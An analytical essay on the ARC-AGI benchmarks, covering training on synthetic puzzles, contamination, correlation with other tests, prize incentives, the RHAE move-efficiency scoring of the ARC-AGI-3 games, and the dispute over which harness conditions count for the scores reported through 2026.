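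A hidden test set does not prevent this. Suppose every hidden puzzle combines two of 50 basic rules. There are 1,225 such pairs, so a generator that makes 100 puzzles for each pair would produce only 122,500 puzzles. A model trained on them has practiced every combination that can appear in the test, although neither the model nor its developer has seen a hidden puzzle. With three rules per puzzle there are 19,600 combinations, which is more work but still feasible. Real puzzles are less regular than this, so no generator covers them perfectly, but partial coverage can still raise scores.

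### Contamination in the large models

Large commercial models have probably had similar practice. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the puzzles as grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colors. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC uses for those digits, so it must have come across ARC material in training. This is unsurprising, since the puzzles have been public since 2019.

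The example doesn't show that Gemini had memorized any answers, or that it would have failed without the training. ARC Prize does not know how much such exposure helps, but GPT-5.2's score fell when symbols replaced the digits, which suggests that the exposure may help a good deal.

ARC Prize calls this a new kind of overfitting. An overfitted model ordinarily memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. Here the model solves new puzzles because the hidden ones closely resemble the public ones and it has learned the domain well. The foundation thinks this still reflects real progress, since earlier language models could not adapt even that far. That seems right, but the score then also depends on how much ARC-like material a model was trained on, which outsiders cannot measure.

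### Correlation with other tests

If ARC-AGI measured only skill at grid puzzles, its scores should correlate only weakly with scores on other tests. Scores on different AI tests generally correlate strongly. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares how models rank on 17 benchmarks and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median is only slightly lower for tests in different categories, such as math and coding. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

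Much of this correlation could come from the passage of time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so scores on tests that cover many years of models will correlate even if the tests measure unrelated abilities. Epoch AI makes this point about its own figures. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* also shows that both static versions of ARC-AGI are part of its overall capabilities index, so a correlation between ARC-AGI and the index is partly built in. That effect is probably small because the index has 59 benchmarks.

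Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why a single dimension captures about half of the variation in scores. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time, each with its own training data, because customers want all of them. Both would produce similar correlations, but only the first would make a rising ARC-AGI score good evidence about untested abilities. Epoch AI leans slightly toward the second. It found a smaller dimension on which Anthropic's models are unusually good at working through computer tasks and comparatively weak at advanced math, which roughly matches Anthropic's focus.

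*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fits four separate skills to the scores of models and people. ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual test called VPCT define one skill, which the researchers named "Fluid Intelligence". Science questions and long computer tasks define two others. This separation supports Chollet's view that the puzzles measure something that knowledge tests miss, but it fits the critics' view equally well, since a knack for visual puzzles would also show up as a separate skill, whatever the researchers called it.

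The result is also fragile. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the repeated runs agreed on the four skills only after the researchers added assumptions about how groups of people rank and how successive models improve. The correlation between ARC-AGI and other tests among models released at about the same time would be more useful, but apparently nobody has published it.

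### How the foundation tries to restore the signal

ARC Prize guards against these problems by tracking cost, keeping puzzles secret and releasing new versions. Its *Leaderboard* plots score against cost per puzzle, and its competition limits computing power. These measures expose systems that succeed through sheer computation, as the o3 preview did. But Pfister and Jud point out that the limits apply only during the test. A team can spend as much as it likes on training beforehand, and a heavily trained model will usually be cheaper to run. A low cost per puzzle can therefore reflect the training that the test is supposed to discount.

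Keeping the test puzzles secret stops people from copying answers, but it does little to stop them from training programs on synthetic puzzles. Secrecy also becomes less effective as the hidden puzzles are reused. Pfister and Jud say that competitors could run their programs on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles several hundred times, and so tune the programs to those puzzles without seeing them.

A score is probably most informative in the first weeks after a new version comes out, before anyone has had time to train for it. When ARC-AGI-2 was released, people succeeded about as often as they had on ARC-AGI-1, while the leading models fell below 5%. The earlier high scores had overstated how well models could handle unfamiliar puzzles, even in the same format. The comparison favors people somewhat, because the foundation set out to make puzzles that were easy for them and hard for AI. The low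 scores were also temporary, and the best competition score passed 90% about 20 months after the launch.

Chollet turned this cycle into a criterion in 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion doesn't depend on any single set of puzzles. If the foundation could no longer find such tasks, that would be more informative than any score. Faisal reports that the foundation plans in early 2027 to release ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test the ability to invent new ideas.

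### What the prize rewards

A prize for the highest score speeds up general progress only if competitors need that progress to score higher. If there is an easier way to win, they will take it. Pfister and Jud saw this in the early competitions, where teams refined their lists of grid operations and trained on artificial puzzles. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

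Developers have a considerable incentive to score well on the test. ARC Prize (2024) knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their priorities to work on it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered $700,000 in 2026. Because it was the contest's final year, the grand prize would go to the top score.

A year before Fields Model's win, the foundation judged that reaching the accuracy target on the static puzzles was mainly an engineering problem, while matching human efficiency still needed new ideas. The rise to 91.25% is consistent with the first claim. It is harder to reconcile with the second, because the winners also had to stay within the computing limits. Either they had new ideas, or those limits were a poor measure of efficient learning. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which are general techniques that competitors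 can nonetheless tailor closely to grids.

The foundation has partly guarded against this by also awarding prizes for ideas. In 2025, the best paper won $50,000 and the best score $25,000. The winners must publish their code, so other researchers can try the methods on different problems. Success there would be better evidence of general progress than the scores. One encouraging sign is that the teams that came first and second on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026 also took the top two places in the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, so at least the teams' skills extend beyond static puzzles.

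## ARC-AGI-3: interactive games and the dispute over test conditions

The ARC Prize Foundation switched from static puzzles to games partly because static puzzles give the solver all the relevant information from the start and make clear what an answer looks like, whereas in most real situations people have to find the information and often work out what to aim for as well. Static puzzles had also become too easy to practice for.

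*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games should require: exploration (acting to gather information), modeling (working out rules that predict what a move will do), goal-setting (deciding what to aim for without instructions) and planning (including changing course when a plan goes wrong). In a public game code-named cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both, notice a pattern in the top left corner and guess that the aim is to copy it.

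### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also treated two games as too similar if a single program that solved both was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

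ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, which gave developers plenty to train on. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 also largely use mechanics absent from the public ones. Developers can still invent any number of games and train models on them, but they have less idea what the hidden games are like.

### Scoring by the number of moves

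Games also let the foundation measure something that static puzzles can't. ARC Prize argued after an early trial that counting a player's moves shows how efficiently the player turns information from the game into a working strategy. The resulting score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. In plain notation:

> Level score: S = [ min(1.15, h / a) ]²
>
> Game score: E = min( Σ w over completed levels, Σ w·S over completed levels ) / Σ w over all levels
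>
> RHAE = average of E over all games

Here a is the number of moves the AI took on a level, and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed that level. The weight w is the level's number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. The first term in the game score stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very fast. (The text of the paper puts the maximum level score at 115%, while the formula squares 1.15 and so allows 132%. This rarely matters, because no game can score above 100%.)

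Suppose a game has five levels. A model matches the human baseline on level 1, takes twice as many moves as the baseline on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4. It earns the full weight of 1 for level 1 and a quarter of the weights for levels 2 and 3, or 0.5 and 0.75, for a total of 2.25 out of 15, or 15%. Without the squaring, it would earn 3.5 out of 15, or 23%. In a six-level game, the same performance would earn 2.25 out of 21, or 11%.

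The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible because a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4% of its weight. But a model stopped on level 2 also cannot attempt the later levels, which carry most of the weight.

RHAE counts only moves. A model can reason for any length of time before each one, and the score doesn't account for that computation or for the model's training. In terms of Chollet's formula, RHAE measures the experience a model needs within the game but not the experience it had beforehand. A model trained on a million similar games could therefore look like a very efficient learner.

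### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two numbers measure different things, since the AI figure is an RHAE score and the human figure means that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each game.

A typical person scores well below 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and its counts add up to 145 completions, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the same kind of records to estimate that the average tester would have scored 48% RHAE.

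These figures may understate what people can do if they persist. Testers got $5 for each game they finished, so they had a reason to abandon a hard game and try another. The median failed attempt across all candidate games lasted 5.9 minutes, though testers had 20.

A forum critic, momom2, accuses the foundation of choosing a metric that guarantees high scores for people and punishes anything slightly worse. The criticism of the human figure is fair, especially since the baseline for each level comes only from people who completed it. But the scoring formula can't explain the low AI scores. The foundation stops models at five times the baseline, so squaring can reduce a score by at most a factor of five. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, so it would have scored at most 2.5% without the squaring.

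### From 0.5% to 100%

Scores stayed very low for about three months, then rose quickly. Karten's *Continual Harness* gives the best verified score at the end of June as 1.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announced the first near-perfect score in September.

The table shows official scores, in percent, on the semi-private games. A harness is the software that shows the model each grid and sends the model's moves to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model maker's own memory features, which for OpenAI's models keep the private reasoning that a model does before it replies.

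| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The December figures come from Faisal. The models' ranking depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard one, while GPT-6.2 Astra has the only perfect score under the other.

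### OpenAI's experiment

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called Sol's 7.8% score "scandalous" for such an otherwise capable model. OpenAI was puzzled too, since Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its staff reviewed the records of play and found two likely causes in the official harness.

First, the harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Second, once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the record had room for at most about 42 grids, while some runs last for hundreds.

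OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarized a long history instead of cutting off the start. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

On the same set of games, the harness raised Sol's score a little under threefold. Noqta concluded that the gain was fivefold, but it compared the 38.3% with Sol's official 7.8%, which comes from a different set, the semi-private games. The foundation has been inconsistent about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

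### The case for a minimal harness

The foundation kept the harness bare because it wants the official leaderboard to show how well a model handles problems that nobody prepared it for, and a clever harness can include its designers' understanding of the games. It also wants to test every company's models in the same way. The original instructions said little more than that the model was playing a game, that its goal was to win and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

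To support this policy, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The foundation took this as clear evidence that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

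The evidence is weaker than that. The researchers worked from three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, so tr87 was apparently unfamiliar too, yet the harness helped enormously there. The harness failed on bp35, which was also one of the two games that people finished least often. The test does show that a harness can help with one game and do nothing for another, which is a good reason not to judge a model by a few selected games.

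momom2 compares the ban on harnesses to forbidding step-by-step reasoning on ARC-AGI-1. The foundation's own account of history lends this some support. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it recalls that such reasoning began as an outside technique for getting more out of GPT-3 and ended up inside OpenAI's o1 model, and it expects the best general ideas from harnesses to follow the same path.

Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepting "general-purpose API settings available to all API users", according to Noqta. OpenAI's two settings are plainly of the second kind. In September the foundation decided to report both conditions side by side.

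It still maintains that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, since a model can write down anything it needs. That is a reasonable requirement for an AGI, but it makes the score partly a measure of note-taking. The human testers kept their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter condition seems closer to how they played. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because their memory features differ.

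### Custom harnesses and the competition

Models have scored close to 100% with harnesses built for the games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. They reached 99% with two Claude models, but they used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, whereas the human testers had only one attempt. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, presumably on the public games, since outside developers can't run the hidden ones themselves. The foundation doesn't accept public scores as a measure of progress toward AGI, because designers can study those games in advance.

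The yearly competition does allow entries built specifically for the games, and scores them on the private set. In a trial contest in 2025, the company Tufa Labs won with a program that learned which moves were likely to change the screen and tried those, scoring 12.58%. ARC Prize later gave the company first place in a milestone round that ended in June 2026, for a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the final contest with 72.56%.

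Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserved for a score of 100%. The first prize for papers went to Alexis Fox, one of the researchers behind the Duke harness, and co-authors. Their method gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done, and lets it search that record with code. The foundation awarded them the prize even though it kept this line of work off the official leaderboard.

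### What the early low scores measured

Before OpenAI's experiment, the foundation had attributed the low scores to failures of reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common problems, based on 160 replays and reasoning records. Models noticed what a key did but didn't turn this into a general rule. They mistook the game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout. They also finished levels without understanding why. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, completed the first level of a game in 37 moves with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then got stuck on the second.

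Some of this looks like forgetting. GPT-5.5 kept switching between theories about what sort of game it was playing, as one would expect if it lost its earlier reasoning after every move. Forgetting is a poorer explanation for Opus 4.7, which tended to settle on a wrong theory and stick to it. Sol's results also suggest that memory was only part of the problem. Even with both settings on, it scored 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. The early scores therefore exaggerated real weaknesses in the models.

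*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) takes the opposite view of the later scores, but its headline claim is at best half right. OpenAI's best score on the semi-private games with the standard harness rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, and the Provider Adapter contributed nothing to this gain. The adapter lets the model keep what it has already worked out, but doesn't supply any strategies for the games.

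ARC Prize's results at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest that Astra could nearly always learn the games. Across those levels, its scores varied only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. Much of the difference is probably due to how well the model's notes preserved what it had learned. Astra's notes were unusually compact, which may be why it did better with the standard harness than earlier models had. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" as a plan for lengthening and shortening colored parts of a mechanism.

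### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, which might eventually solve the games but would need many more moves to explore them. It acknowledges that this was wrong. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models seem either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people.

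This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something unfamiliar from as little experience as a person needs, which is close to what Chollet set out to measure. However, the comparison is uneven in two ways. The testers earned money for finishing games, so they had little reason to save moves by thinking longer. Astra could think at length before each move, but this was expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus the bonus for finishing.

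The foundation calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

### Moving the goalposts

A critic could fairly ask whether any score would satisfy the foundation. momom2 suspects that the foundation banned harnesses to keep its test from being obsolete before release. Now that models have beaten the test, the foundation is preparing a harder one.

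The foundation replies in *ARC-AGI-3* that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, which by definition changes as AI improves. This position is consistent, because a machine that can't learn most of what people learn easily isn't an AGI, but a machine that passes one test of such learning may still fail others. ARC Prize also says it made clear at the launch that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

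ARC Prize's publicity has been less careful. When it released its data on human players, it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." But that argument depended on the low AI scores as well as the human data, and those scores were partly due to the harness. ARC Prize also chooses each new kind of task because current models fail at it. First scores on a new version will therefore be near zero whether AGI is close or far away, which makes them poor evidence of the remaining gap.

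ARC-AGI-4, with its planned focus on inventing new ideas, may make the charge of "moving the goalposts" harder to answer. Until now, the foundation has kept only puzzles and games that at least two members of the public could solve without training. A test of the kind of invention ordinary people do, such as finding a new way to carry the shopping, would fit that standard. But if ARC-AGI-4 demands ideas that only exceptional people have, the foundation will be comparing AI with a different group of humans, and the charge will be fair.
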